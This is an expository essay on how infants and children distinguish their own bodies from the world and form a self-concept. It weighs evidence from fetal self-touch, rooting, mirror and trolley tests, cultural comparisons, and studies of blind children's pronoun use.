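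The motor command indicates who moved the hand. If a parent lifts the baby's hand to the baby's cheek, the baby feels both touches without having sent a command, so the touches alone indicate only whose body it is. In adults the two kinds of information usually support each other. *The dynamic bodily self across lifespan* (Jahanian Najafabadi, Longo and Liepelt, 2026) reviews the research and concludes that people have a stronger sense that a limb is theirs, and that they are moving it, when the feedback from a movement matches what the brain predicted. Matching signals can also mislead, as in the rubber hand illusion, where well-timed strokes make people feel that a rubber hand belongs to them.

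A dental injection removes one of the signals. For an hour or so, the patient feels the lip with their fingers but feels nothing in the lip itself, as if they were handling a piece of rubber. In the table's terms, the lip is now like the blanket. The patient still knows the lip is theirs because they have many other ways of knowing, but a baby still working out the extent of its body would have fewer.

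### Self-touch before and just after birth

Babies begin to feel such pairs of sensations long before birth. Delafield-Butt and Ciaunica (2024), in *Sensorimotor foundations of self-consciousness in utero*, review the observations, mostly made with ultrasound. The embryo first bends its head or rump sideways at 7 weeks and 2 days of gestational age. By 8 weeks it moves its trunk and limbs, and thumb sucking appears at 10 to 15 weeks. Between 14 and 22 weeks the hand comes to move more slowly toward an eye than toward the mouth, as if the fetus were allowing for the eye's greater sensitivity. From 19 weeks the mouth may open before the hand reaches it, whereas younger fetuses tend to open it only after the hand has arrived. Twins touch themselves, the placenta and each other with measurably different pressure and acceleration.

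Nerves spread gradually into the skin on top of a fetus's head, so for a time skin that can feel lies next to skin that can't. Fetuses often touch the area around this boundary, and their touching shifts with it as the nerves spread. When a hand moves from the skin that can feel to the skin that can't, the fetus goes from the two sensations of double touch to one, even though it is still touching its own head. Delafield-Butt and Ciaunica describe this as testing the boundaries of "self" and "other". Fetuses may instead just be returning to places where touching produces a noticeable change. Either way, they get a lot of practice with the difference between one sensation and two, without relying on sight or hearing.

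Delafield-Butt and Ciaunica go further and write that by 18 weeks the fetus moves its hands with awareness of what it will feel. The ultrasound evidence doesn't show that. The slower approach to the eye is good evidence that the fetal nervous system predicts the results of movements, but this can happen without awareness, as when adults' nervous systems predict and correct for shifts of posture that the adults never notice. Elsewhere in the review, Delafield-Butt and Ciaunica acknowledge that behaviour is a limited guide to self-awareness, and that researchers have yet to establish how these early perceptions relate to experience.

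*Differential rooting response by neonates* (Rochat and Hespos, 1997) compared how babies respond to their own touch and to someone else's. It examined rooting, in which a baby turns towards a touch on its cheek with its mouth open and its tongue working. Five newborns and eleven four-week-old infants were observed when they happened to bring a hand to their own cheek and when the experimenter touched their cheek with an index finger. The newborns rooted significantly more to the experimenter's finger, while the four-week-olds rooted more to their own hand.

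Manneschi, Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolded acquisition of a robot self–world distinction in a layered architecture model*, write that a touch on a newborn's cheek triggers rooting except when the infant touches itself. This overstates the original result. Rochat and Hespos reported only that rooting was more frequent after an experimenter's touch than after the infant's own, in five newborns. The two kinds of touch also differed in more than their source. An experimenter's fingertip probably doesn't land in the same place, or with the same pressure, as a wandering fist, and a baby bringing its hand to its face may be in a different mood from one lying still.

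The reversal at four weeks makes the result harder to interpret. The older babies still responded differently to the two touches, so they could presumably tell them apart, but rooting isn't simply a sign that a baby has felt a touch other than its own. Rochat and Hespos suggest that the change has to do with learning and with older infants' new goals. For instance, a baby that has discovered the pleasure of sucking its fingers has good reason to turn towards them.

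In another experiment, Maria Laura Filippetti and her colleagues used a brush to stroke the cheeks of babies 12 to 100 hours old while the babies watched a video of another infant's face being stroked. The babies looked longer when the strokes they saw matched the strokes they felt, but not when the video was upside down. Filippetti told New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) that this didn't prove with certainty that the babies had identified themselves. It does suggest that newborns notice when a touch coincides with something else, an ability that double touch requires. A blind baby couldn't take this test, but it would feel the same kind of match when its hand touched its cheek.

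Researchers disagree about whether babies are born with some representation of their body or learn it from such coincidences. De Klerk, Filippetti and Rigato, in *The development of body representations*, now argue for learning by association. The question is difficult to settle because even a baby tested on its first day has already spent months touching its face in the womb.

### Finding a touch on the body

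Knowing that a touch is on one's own body is easier than knowing where on the body it is. Babies seem to explore themselves from the top down. *Independent development of the Reach and the Grasp in spontaneous self-touching* reports on 42 infants filmed from within a few days of birth to about 24 weeks. According to the summary in *Fetal Origin of Sensorimotor Behavior*, the infants at first touched mainly their head, torso, arms and hands. They began to touch their hips and upper thighs frequently at 12 weeks, and their knees and feet after 20 weeks. DiMercurio and colleagues, whose study features in the editorial *Body Representations, Peripersonal Space, and the Self*, found that infants a few weeks old touched about twenty areas of the body with each hand and often moved from one to another. These findings roughly fit Condillac's guess about how a statue would begin.

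An infant's brain distinguishes touches on different parts of the body well before the infant can respond specifically with the limb that was touched. According to *Development of body knowledge as measured by arm differentiation in infants*, two-month-olds' brain responses to touches on the mouth, hands and feet have a layout similar to that in adults. But when researchers attached a buzzer to one hand or foot, three-month-olds moved their whole body. Infants did not respond more specifically with that limb until five to six months.

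The ability to reach for a touch on one's own body takes longer still to develop. In *Reaching to the Self*, Leed, Chinn and Lockman (2019) placed small vibrating targets on the heads and arms of 78 infants aged 7 to 21 months and recorded whether they could reach them. Older infants did better, and which hand infants used depended on where the target was. Infants who located the target by eye were also more likely to reach it. In an earlier conference poster on the same task, *Sensorimotor Body Maps Integrate with Visual Input during the First Two Years*, Chinn, Leed and colleagues (2017) reported that seeing the target helped at younger ages.

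That could mean that blind infants learn the layout of their bodies more slowly. But the infants in these experiments could all see, and a child who can see will naturally come to rely on sight. The results don't show how well a child would do after practising without sight from the start. Besides, no infant can see a target on its own forehead, so reaching there must depend on touch and on the felt position of the arm. Chinn, Noonan and colleagues (2019), in *Development of Infant Reaching Strategies to Tactile Targets on the Face*, examined this by buzzing eight places on infants' faces about every other week, from just under 2 months of age to 11 months. Later papers that the University of Texas lists with this research report that infants map the face for reaching during the first year, and that locating touches helps them in the mirror test.

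A newborn may therefore be able to tell its own touch from another person's a year or more before it can reliably touch the spot that itches. At first, double touch marks out the body only vaguely, without a precise layout.

### Is telling self from world the same as being aware of oneself?

Robots can be used to test whether signals of this kind could distinguish a body from its surroundings. Manneschi and colleagues simulated a humanoid robot with 23 joints, laid it on its back under a revolving cot mobile, and had it wave its arms at random. A neural network received the image from the robot's camera together with the positions and speeds of its joints. It had two pathways, and one of them had to reconstruct the state of the joints as well as the image, which pushed it to keep the parts of the image that changed when the joints did. After training, this pathway reproduced the robot's body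 and the other reproduced the mobile. The robot had no sense of touch, so double touch can't be the only way to separate a body from its surroundings. This doesn't refute Husserl, because his imagined subject had only sight, while the robot could also sense its joints. However, the researchers built one pathway for the self and one for the world, so the network had to learn what belonged in each but not that there were two things to distinguish. In *Building a robotic self*, Butz, Hafner and Lanillos (2026) describe robots that recognise the effects of their own movements by predicting them, and they deliberately leave the question of experience aside. Tanaka adds that an outside observer can't find out whether a robot is aware of starting its own movements.

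The same difficulty arises with newborns. If a network can sort signals into "self" and "world" without feeling anything, then a baby's ability to sort them doesn't show that it is aware of itself. Most people are confident that babies feel things, but not that robots do, and this confidence doesn't come from rooting experiments.

Rochat (2019), in *Self-Unity as Ground Zero of Learning and Development*, nevertheless argues that babies are implicitly aware of themselves from birth, meaning that a newborn experiences its body as one organised thing among others. He cites the rooting results, and newborns who bring a hand to their mouth when they taste something sweet, opening the mouth before the hand arrives. He doesn't think these movements can be reflexes, because they are flexible and directed at a goal, while a reflex is a fixed response to a trigger. He also argues that infants learn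 so fast, and in such an orderly way, that they must start out with a unified self, since a jumble of unconnected sensations could never develop into one.

Rochat makes a good case against the old idea that newborns can't tell themselves from their surroundings. His general argument for awareness is less convincing. Orderly learning does require a baby's nervous system to treat the body as a unit, but it isn't clear why the baby must also *experience* it as one.

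Part of the disagreement comes from a broad notion of self-perception that Rochat takes from the psychologist James Gibson. Gibson held that anyone who perceives the world also perceives themselves in it, because information about the two always comes together. Someone who sees that a ball is within reach, for example, also learns something about their arm. Rochat and Striano (2000) accept that, if so, any organism that perceives and acts flexibly in pursuit of its goals perceives itself. Newborns certainly perceive themselves in this sense, but so do cats and crows, and the notion tells us little about what leads to "I" in humans.

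The phenomenologists Shaun Gallagher and Dan Zahavi are among the philosophers who hold that a minimal self comes with every experience. Zahavi writes that in any experience "there is a minimal sense in which it is given as my experience", a quality philosophers often call "for-me-ness" or "mineness". Gallagher thinks infants have it from very early on, citing their awareness of their bodies, their sensitivity to the effects of their own movements, and newborn imitation.

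Imitation of faces by very young infants would be striking evidence of an inborn sense of the body, but there is serious doubt that it happens. In the best-known experiments, which Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore published in 1977, an adult stuck out their tongue or opened their mouth and the infants appeared to do the same. The infants had never seen their own faces, so to imitate the adult they would have needed some way to match the face they saw to the face they could only feel. Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 infants repeatedly in their first nine weeks and reported in 2016 that they found no imitation, because the infants were just as likely to stick out their tongues when they saw something else. Meltzoff and others dispute that analysis. Rochat, whose argument the finding would support, calls it controversial and lists it last among his evidence for an inborn sense of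 the body's layout. The finding is too doubtful to rely on much, and even if it holds up, it concerns babies who can see. A blind baby's sense of its own face would have to come from touch and movement.

*For-me-ness* (Sá Pereira, 2026) is the most detailed recent attack on this use of infant research. Sá Pereira accepts that experience has a point of view and that people ordinarily take their experiences to be their own, but rejects the further claim that every experience contains a felt quality of mineness. He argues that explaining the infant results requires only what he calls egocentric registration. The brain records where things are relative to the body, and what usually follows from which movement, without the infant being conscious of any of this as its own. A newborn that treats its own touch differently from a stranger's may be like Perry's man in the bar, who reaches for his beer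 without having to represent himself.

Sá Pereira also complains that nothing could count against the phenomenologists' claim. Musicians and climbers often say that their sense of self disappeared while they were absorbed in what they were doing, but Zahavi can reply that it was still there in the background. Critics have compared this to believing that a refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever one opens the door. Zahavi answers that the comparison wrongly treats self-awareness as looking at an object. Sá Pereira finds this answer unsatisfying because whether self-awareness could be anything else is part of the dispute.

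Sá Pereira is right that the infant studies don't support mineness, but they don't count against it either. Every result described here, from the fetus's slow approach to its eye to the one-year-old's reach for a buzzer, could come from a child with or without the feeling. Sá Pereira admits that he can't refute mineness from people's descriptions of their experience, and he notes that Zahavi offers the research on infancy less as proof than as a check that his own view fits the facts. Sá Pereira argues that we shouldn't believe in an extra ingredient that explains nothing. That is a reasonable policy, but we can't confirm his conclusion by asking newborns whether they have the feeling.

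Sá Pereira also does not dispute the weaker claim that an experience is always *someone's*. But nobody in this debate suggests that a baby with its hand on its cheek is thinking about itself. Rochat dates an explicit idea of "me" to the second year of life. He thinks other people and language help bring it about, but he says it is still unknown what starts the change before children can talk.

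## When do children form a concept of themselves, and how can it be tested?

Rochat's date for the first explicit idea of "me" is based largely on a mirror test. In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup gave chimpanzees several days with a mirror, then anaesthetised them and put red marks on their faces. When they woke and saw their reflections, they reached for the marks on their own faces. Beulah Amsterdam tried a similar test on human infants in 1972, after their mothers had dabbed rouge on the side of the infants' noses. Psychologists have since treated mirror self-recognition as the standard sign of a self-concept, although blind children can't take the test.

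### The mirror test and its timetable

Yeung, Askitis and colleagues (2022), in *Emerging Self-Representation Presents a Challenge When Perspectives Conflict*, ran the test in four steps. The child first got used to the mirror. The experimenter then covered it and secretly marked the child's nose. After uncovering the mirror, the experimenter watched what the child did, then pointed at the reflection and asked, "Who is that?" A child who reaches for the mark before seeing the reflection may have felt it, so experimenters check that no child does this.

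Laboratories differ on what counts as passing, so the same child could pass in one and fail in another. Yeung and colleagues passed children who touched the mark, said their own name, or said a word such as "me". Filippetti and Tsakiris (2018), in *Just Before I Recognize Myself*, didn't count words, but they did pass children who stared at the mark and looked embarrassed.

In Western samples, about half of children pass the mirror test by 18 months and nearly all by 24 months, according to *How does the developing mind construct a self?* (Southgate, 2026). Southgate calls a child's first self-concept a "skeleton", which later fills out with the child's preferences and beliefs. The mirror test doesn't quite test for a self-concept, because a self-concept has to be available without a prompt. A child who passes has connected the face in the mirror with a face they can otherwise only feel,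 but the reflection prompted them.

### Where the test falls in Rochat's five levels

In *Five levels of self-awareness as they unfold early in life*, Rochat (2003) places mirror self-recognition in the middle of a sequence that runs from birth to age four or five. Rochat describes each level by how someone would respond to a mirror, starting at level 0, where there is no self-awareness.

- Level 0, confusion: the reflection seems to be more of the world, or another creature. A canary will sing courtship songs to its own image.
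- Level 1, differentiation: the image is unlike anything else in view because it moves exactly when the viewer feels themselves move.
- Level 2, situation: the viewer explores how the movements they feel relate to the image "out there" on the surface.
- Level 3, identification: the image is "me", and the child reaches for the mark.
- Level 4, permanence: the child also recognises themselves in old photographs and films, where they are younger, somewhere else and wearing different clothes.
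- Level 5, self-consciousness: the child considers how they appear to other people, and can feel pride or shame about it.

Rochat uses the mirror to explain all the levels, but the evidence for the first two doesn't depend on it. For level 1 he cites the newborns who rooted more to an experimenter's finger than to their own hand. For level 2 he cites an experiment in which infants sucked on a pacifier that produced sounds. The pitch either rose and fell with the pressure of the mouth or varied at random. Two-month-olds, but not newborns, sucked differently in the two conditions. A blind infant could take part in either experiment. But for level 3, where Rochat thinks the child first has an explicit idea of "me", his main evidence is the mirror test.

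By about two years, children often respond to their reflection by freezing, tucking in their heads or hiding their faces. Rochat suggests that they have discovered a gap between how they feel from within and how they look to others. He compares them with adults of the Biami, a people of Papua New Guinea, who had presumably never seen a clear reflection before the anthropologist Edmund Carpenter showed them a mirror. The adults covered their mouths, ducked their heads and then stood staring at themselves. They surely had a self-concept already but didn't know what they looked like, and a blind person may lack the same knowledge.

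### Does touch lead sight?

If children first know their faces by touch, practice touching their faces might help them pass the mirror test. Lisa Chinn, Jeffrey Lockman and two colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *Current Biology* in 2024. According to UT Austin's *First Recognition of Self in the Mirror Is Spurred by Touch*, they placed small vibrating discs on the foreheads and cheeks of children of about 14 months, who reached up and touched them. The researchers then turned the children towards a mirror and watched them reach for the discs again. Each child then took the standard mirror test. The researchers repeated the procedure every month until the child passed or reached 21 months.

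The children with this practice recognised themselves on average about two months earlier than children usually do. They were also ahead of two control groups without the practice, according to the study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Touch and See*. The abstract calls self-touch an "intermodal gateway", meaning that children first learn to find places on their bodies by touch and can then find places they see only in a mirror.

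This is good evidence that experience with touch helps children pass, and against the older view that mirror self-recognition simply matures with the brain. It is weaker evidence that touch *alone* helps. *Self-recognition* (2024), a commentary in the same journal, points out that the infants touched the discs while viewing themselves in a mirror. They were therefore practising what the test requires, which is matching a felt place to a seen place. Adding a group that reached for the discs without a mirror would show how much of the benefit came from touch.

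Filippetti and Tsakiris found less evidence that touch helps infants recognise themselves. They showed 18-month-olds a photograph of themselves beside one of another infant while a hand on the screen stroked both faces. A brush stroked the infant's real cheek either at the same moment or three seconds later. The researchers expected infants who were about to start recognising themselves to look more at their own face when the strokes were simultaneous. Of the 26 infants they analysed, the 11 who failed the mirror test looked longer at their own photograph, but the timing of the brush made no difference. Filippetti and Tsakiris concluded that learning what one's face looks like may matter more at this stage than matching touch with sight. However, they had to exclude 23 other infants who were more interested in the brush than in the screen, and touch may have mattered most for these children.

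### Whose toys do children remember?

Adults remember things related to themselves better than things related to other people. For example, they can usually name more celebrities who share their first name than celebrities with another equally familiar name. In *The self-reference memory bias is preceded by an other-reference bias in infancy* (2025), Grosse Wiesmann, Rothmaler and colleagues asked whether this bias appears when children begin to recognise themselves.

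The researchers tested 73 Danish-speaking children of about 18 months. Each child sat in front of two boxes, one for the child and one for a puppet called Sven. The experimenter presented 16 unfamiliar handmade toys for about ten seconds each, saying whether each toy was for the child or for Sven before putting it in the matching box. The children then saw a photograph of each toy next to an altered version, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. If they consistently preferred either the original or the altered pictures, they must have remembered something about the toys.

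The 34 children who passed the mirror test spent, on average, about 52 per cent of their looking time on the original toy when it was theirs and 48 per cent when it was Sven's. For the 37 who failed, the figures were 51 and 53 per cent. The two differences ran in opposite directions, but both were small. The interaction between passing the mirror test and owning the toy had an effect size (partial eta squared) of 0.079, which is medium by the usual convention.

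The researchers measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under its rival, and values between 1 and 3 count as weak evidence at most. The Bayes factor for the interaction was 4.3. Among the children who passed, the advantage for their own toys had an effect size (a rank correlation) of 0.37 and a Bayes factor of only 2.7, which Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues call "anecdotal". It wasn't even clear that these children remembered their own toys, because the Bayes factor for that was 0.96, and a value of 1 favours neither hypothesis.

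The other group showed a bias of similar size in the opposite direction (an effect size of 0.32). There was moderate evidence that these children remembered Sven's toys (a Bayes factor of 8.2), while the data on their own toys were about four times more probable if they had not remembered them than if they had. Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues suggest that infants depend so heavily on other people that they first attend to what matters to others. But they hadn't predicted this result, so it needs its own replication. The children who passed were also about a week older on average, and there was only weak evidence that the groups didn't differ in age.

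A second experiment tested 82 German-speaking children aged 20 to 40 months, mostly on computers at home. These older children did remember their own toys, with a Bayes factor of 6.8 and an effect size of 0.30, and showed no sign of remembering the puppet's. The bias didn't grow with age. This result makes the self-bias in toddlers more credible, but adds no evidence about when it begins. According to their parents, all the children in the analysis already recognised themselves in mirrors, so the experiment couldn't compare them with children who didn't.

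Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues also asked parents whether the children used their own names or words such as "I", "me" and "mine". They found no link between either of these and whose toys a child remembered, in either experiment. But the Bayes factors lay between about 0.4 and 1, which is too weak to establish whether there is a link. The one for pronouns at 18 months was 0.999, meaning the data were almost exactly as probable with a link as without one. The results therefore don't show that a self-concept develops separately from the pronoun.

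### What does passing prove?

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argued in the 1990s that a chimpanzee could use a mirror to inspect its body without having any concept of itself. It would only have to distinguish signals that come from its own body from those that come from elsewhere, as any animal must to avoid bumping into things. *A longitudinal study of the emerging self* (Kristen-Antonow, Sodian and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar "lean" interpretation, in which children pass the mirror test by matching movements they feel with movements they see.

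Matching seen movements to felt ones can't fully explain how children pass the mirror test. Infants as young as three months notice when a live image of their legs doesn't match what they feel, more than a year before most of them pass the test. Mark Nielsen, Thomas Suddendorf and Virginia Slaughter found that two-year-olds could use a mirror to find a sticker on their legs, but not when the experimenters had put them into trousers they hadn't seen. After looking at the trousers for 30 seconds, they found stickers on their legs as often as on their faces. The trousers didn't change the match between felt and seen movement, so the children must have been relying on an expectation of how they looked.

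But expecting to look a certain way isn't obviously the same as thinking about oneself. Chinn's result also gives some support to Heyes. If practice at reaching for buzzing discs brings success forward by two months, part of what holds younger children back may be that they are less skilled at finding places on the face. Chinn and colleagues call mirror self-recognition a "perception-action achievement".

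The best reply to Heyes is that passing goes together with abilities that have nothing to do with reaching. Southgate lists several, including the use of personal pronouns, embarrassment, empathy and the memory difference between passers and non-passers. Yeung and colleagues add that 18-month-olds who passed showed more signs of conflict, measured by the widening of their pupils, when they knew that a ball had moved and a character on the screen did not. This would be expected if they had begun to represent their own view as well as the character's. The evidence is fragile, though, because the difference appeared only when the researchers followed pupil size from moment to moment, not when they averaged it over the time windows they had chosen in advance.

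A correlation also doesn't show whether one new concept causes all these changes. In a master's thesis, Edison tested 90 children aged 15 to 23 months on the mirror test, names and pronouns, photographs of themselves, and finding an object by its reflection, and found that these abilities developed independently. This counts against the idea that a self-concept appears at one moment and makes all of them possible, though Southgate could answer that each ability also requires something else, such as vocabulary.

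Children take longer to recognise themselves at another time. Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues showed children a video, recorded three minutes earlier, in which they had a sticker on them, and only the four-year-olds often reached up to remove it. Younger children have trouble connecting any video with the room they are in, even one of a surprising object, so their failure needn't mean that they have no idea of themselves in the past. Kristen-Antonow and colleagues followed 89 German children and found that passing the mirror test at 24 months only weakly predicted passing the delayed test at four. The children's responses to being imitated at 12 months were a better predictor.

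Passing the mirror test seems to be reasonable evidence that a child has at least the beginnings of a self-concept, especially when the child also says "me". Chinn's experiment suggests a way to check this. If practice with the discs speeds up the development of a self-concept, the trained children should also start to remember their own toys better at an earlier age. They should pass the mirror test without this improvement in memory if practice only improves their reaching.

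### Children who leave the mark alone

Failing the mirror test is much harder to interpret than passing it. An early study of a Bedouin group found that infants with no experience of mirrors passed at the same age as Israeli infants who were used to them, and psychologists often cite it as evidence that the timetable is universal. Later studies found large differences between cultures. *Developmental Consequences of Early Parenting Experiences* (2004), by Heidi Keller and her colleagues, reports that toddlers in middle-class Greek families recognised themselves earlier than the children of Nso farmers in Cameroon. The Nso children were ahead on self-regulation, which includes complying with adults' requests.

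Broesch and colleagues (2010), in *Cultural Variations in Children's Mirror Self-Recognition*, tested 133 children aged three to four and a half in Fiji, Saint Lucia, Grenada and Peru, and compared them with children in the United States and Canada. Most of the North American children responded to the mark on themselves, but far fewer of the others did. In rural Kenya, only two of 82 children passed, according to *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test*, a bird study that cites the same research.

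A healthy four-year-old in Fiji who leaves the mark alone surely still has a concept of themselves. Broesch and colleagues suggest that children brought up to comply with adults may assume the experimenter put the mark there for a reason, and so not touch it. Keller's group thinks the self-concept itself may differ, because parents who spend more time face to face with their infants, and less in bodily contact, may encourage them to think of themselves as separate individuals earlier. The first explanation fits the older children better. For 18-month-olds, the mirror test can't distinguish between the two explanations, so a second kind of test is needed.

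### The body as an obstacle

Jean Piaget watched his 18-month-old daughter try to pick up a rag while she was standing on it. She pulled without success, but soon worked out that she had to step off. Ross, Yilmaz and colleagues (2016), in *Cultural differences in self-recognition*, describe how Chris Moore and his colleagues turned this into an experiment in 2007. They fixed a mat to the axle of a toy shopping trolley, stood a child on the mat and encouraged the child to push the trolley to their mother. The child's weight on the mat kept the trolley from moving.

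More 21-month-olds than 15-month-olds realised that they had to get off the mat. When a heavy object lay on the mat instead, the two ages did equally well, so the older children hadn't just become better at removing obstacles. Results on the mirror test correlated moderately with the version using the child's own body, but not with the version using the object. Moore and colleagues concluded that the mirror test concerns the self as someone with a recognisable appearance, while the trolley test concerns the self as an object among others, whose weight affects things.

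Celia Brownell, Stephanie Zerwas and Geetha Ramani studied children's understanding of their own body size in the same year. Children between 17 and 30 months seriously tried to put on doll's clothes, sit on doll's furniture and squeeze through a door much too narrow for them. These errors became rarer with age. Brownell, Nichols and colleagues again found improvement between 20 and 30 months in a later study of 61 children, *The Head Bone's Connected to the Neck Bone* (2010). Performance on these tasks was linked to the usual measures of self-awareness because both improve with age, so the link doesn't show that one depends on the other.

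Ross and colleagues gave the mirror test and the trolley test to children aged 15 to 18 months in a Zambian village and in the cities of Dundee and Istanbul. The groups ranked in a completely different order on the two tests. Jarrett (2016) gives the pass rates in *Cross-cultural studies of toddler self-awareness have been using an unfair test*.

| Group | Children in the study | Passed the mirror test | Passed the trolley test |
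|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish | 31 | 47% | 23% |
| Turkish | 22 | 41% | 57% |
| Zambian | 33 | 15% | 50% |

The Zambian children did worse on the mirror test and the Scottish children did worse on the trolley test, so either test used alone would have made one group seem behind. A child who passed one test was no more likely to pass the other. Ross and colleagues attribute the differences to whether a culture encourages children to see themselves as separate or as connected to others, but their measures of how mothers played with their children explained little. The groups were also small, and nine Zambian children refused to approach the trolley, which none of them had seen before. The safest conclusion is that a toddler can fail either test for reasons unrelated to whether they have a self-concept.

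Passing the trolley test isn't decisive either. A child might have learned that stepping off an object frees it, without having any thought about themselves. Moore's comparison with the heavy object makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Which tests could a blind child take?

The trolley test is the easiest to adapt. *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success* (2017) points out that an elephant can pass a similar test without recognising an image or caring about a mark on its body. A blind child could feel with their hands that the mat is joined to the trolley, feel the trolley resist, and push it towards their mother's voice. For a child who can't yet walk or can't hear, the experimenter could tie a favourite toy to a blanket the child is sitting on. The experimenter would still need the heavy object as a comparison, because a child who has never seen a mat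 catch under someone's feet may know less about obstacles in general.

Brownell's size tasks need more care to adapt for blind children. In the door task, the child could see the parent through an opening in the narrow door. A blind child could instead explore two openings by hand and hear the parent on the other side. In the doll's clothes task, a sighted toddler who tries to force a foot into a tiny shoe is counted as making an error, because they could have seen that it was too small. But a blind toddler may naturally measure the shoe by trying it on. The experimenter would have to let the child handle the shoe first and count as errors only attempts that continue after it has plainly failed to fit.

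Another of Brownell's tasks would work well through touch. An experimenter put a sticker on an assistant's elbow, neck or forehead, without naming the place, and asked the child to put one in the same place on their own body. A blind or deafblind child could find the sticker on the assistant's body by hand and then place their own. This would test whether the child can match another person's body to theirs without having seen either. Passing wouldn't by itself show that the child had a self-concept, since the assistant's body prompts each response.

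Questionnaires for parents require no apparatus. *Who Am I?* (2024) used one to follow 74 children aged 14 to 36 months for three months, and found that growth in self-reflection was associated with growth in pretend play, imitation, pointing and helpful behaviour. But parents of a blind child would need different questions, because pointing, for instance, usually directs someone's eyes.

The toy experiment comes closest to testing for a self-concept that no bodily sensation prompts, and it too could work without sight. The child could tell the two boxes apart by texture and position, handle each toy before it went into its box, and later receive the original toy in one hand and the altered version in the other. Researchers would measure how long the child explored each one instead of how long the child looked at it. The experiment relied on the words "this toy is for you", so a child without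 hearing or language would have to learn whose box was whose another way, by being allowed to play with the contents of only one.

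## What changes when a child grows up without sight?

Psychologists drew conclusions about blind children's self-concepts long before anyone adapted such tests for them. In the 1960s and 1970s, the psychoanalyst Selma Fraiberg and her team at the University of Michigan followed ten children blind from birth. They chose children with no other known disability because many blind children also have brain damage or hearing loss, either of which could delay speech and play. The team visited the families and advised the parents, so these children may have done better than other blind children of the time.

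### Late "I" and little play with dolls

Fraiberg and Adelson (1975), in *Self-representation in language and play*, argue that learning personal pronouns is closely linked to being able to represent oneself with a symbol, and that sight helps with both. Kathie, the child they described in most detail, talked readily at three, but she confused "I" with "you" and didn't pretend that a doll was a person, let alone herself. She was over four before she used "I" reliably, and by then she had begun to pretend with dolls.

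Using "I" correctly and pretending with a doll are plausibly connected, because in both the child treats themselves as one person among others. To use "I" correctly, a child has to handle the fact that other speakers call themselves "I" too. When a child puts a doll to bed and scolds it for getting up, the doll stands for a child, often themselves. Sight constantly shows children that other people have bodies like their own.

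But a doll looks like a person more than it feels like one. It is small, hard and cool, it doesn't breathe, and its painted mouth can't be felt. A blind child who ignores a doll may not notice that it resembles a person. This would make doll play, like the mirror test, a poor test of whether the child can represent themselves.

Pretending with the voice is a fairer test, and blind children do it early. Andersen, Dunlea and Kekelis (1984), in *Blind children's language*, recorded six children with varying degrees of sight between the ages of nine months and three years four months. The blind children soon took on roles in speech but had clear trouble using this kind of talk in conversation, where the meaning of a word can shift with the speaker. The totally blind children also learned many of their first words as fixed labels. They were slow to apply a word to new things and hardly ever stretched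 one too far, the way sighted toddlers do when they call every animal "dog". So a blind child could have many words and some pretend play and still find "I" and "you" difficult.

### One child in four

A 1999 study by the psychologist Miguel Pérez-Pereira casts doubt on how general this difficulty is. He followed five children for more than a year. Three were totally blind, one was partially sighted and one could see. At the start, their ages ranged from nine months to nearly two and a half years. He analysed every word they used for a person, and every word such as "here" or "there" whose meaning depends on where the speaker is.

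The blind children began to use personal terms as early as the sighted child. Only one of the four blind or partially sighted children often reversed pronouns. The usual explanation for these reversals is that a child hears adults call them "you" and copies it, but Pérez-Pereira found that copying didn't account for all of the cases.

The study had only one sighted child for comparison, so it can't establish how common late or reversed pronouns are among blind children. It does show that a child can learn "I" on time without ever seeing anyone. Sight therefore isn't necessary for learning "I", but Fraiberg and Adelson claimed only that it helps. It could help most children even if some blind children manage well without it, perhaps because of how their parents talk to them. Peters (1987) points out that parents of sighted children rely on shared gaze and pointing to show what words refer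 to, and that not all parents of blind children find a substitute.

Sighted children sometimes reverse pronouns too. Morgenstern describes French children who briefly said *tu* ("you") or *il* ("he") where they meant *je* ("I"). Even some signing children make this mistake, although their sign for "me" is a point at their own chest.

A child who reverses pronouns may still be thinking about herself. Suppose a thirsty girl says "You want juice" and then holds out her hand for the cup. She uses the wrong word but apparently means herself. Anscombe's "A"-users could follow the rule for "I" without being self-conscious, and a child like this could be self-conscious while breaking it. Pronouns are therefore weaker evidence than either side in this dispute would like.

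### The comparison with autism

Autistic children also reverse pronouns, repeat other people's phrases and do little pretend play. The British psychologist and psychoanalyst Peter Hobson argued that blind and autistic children share these traits for related reasons. A sighted toddler who is delighted by a dog can see their father shrink from it, and so learn that the same thing can seem different to different people. Hobson thought that children learn from many such episodes that they have a point of view of their own, and that they need to understand this to use "I" and "you" correctly. A blind child can't see what other people are reacting to, while an autistic child can see it but is less drawn into the other person's reaction.

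Pérez-Pereira and Conti-Ramsden dispute the comparison in *Language Development and Social Interaction in Blind Children*, and Pérez-Pereira returns to it in a new preface to the book. They think the same behaviour can have quite different causes in the two groups. A blind child may repeat someone's words to keep a conversation going when they can't see whether the other person is still paying attention.

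Hobson's follow-up work gives some support to this objection. In 2010 he and Tony Lee reported on nine blind children who had met the criteria for autism eight years earlier. Only one still did, a far smaller proportion than among the sighted autistic children in the study. If blind children mostly grow out of these features, whatever they were missing must be available in some other form, such as tone of voice, touch or, later, conversation. This counts against the idea that children need to see other people's attitudes, though they may still need access to them in some form, as Hobson proposed.

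### A rubber hand that blind people don't take for their own

Much of the more recent research concerns how blind adults feel their bodies, and it relies heavily on the rubber hand illusion. In the usual version, a person looks at a rubber hand while their own hand lies behind a screen, and an experimenter strokes both hands with paintbrushes at the same time. After a couple of minutes, most people feel the strokes on the rubber hand and feel as if it were theirs. When asked to point to their real hand, they point too close to the rubber one.

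A version that uses touch alone produces something like a false double touch. The participant wears a blindfold and rests both hands on a table, with a rubber right hand between them. The experimenter uses the participant's left index finger to stroke the rubber hand, and at the same moment strokes the participant's real right hand in the same place. Participants feel a hand under their left finger and a finger on their right hand, so many sighted people have the impression that they are touching their own right hand.

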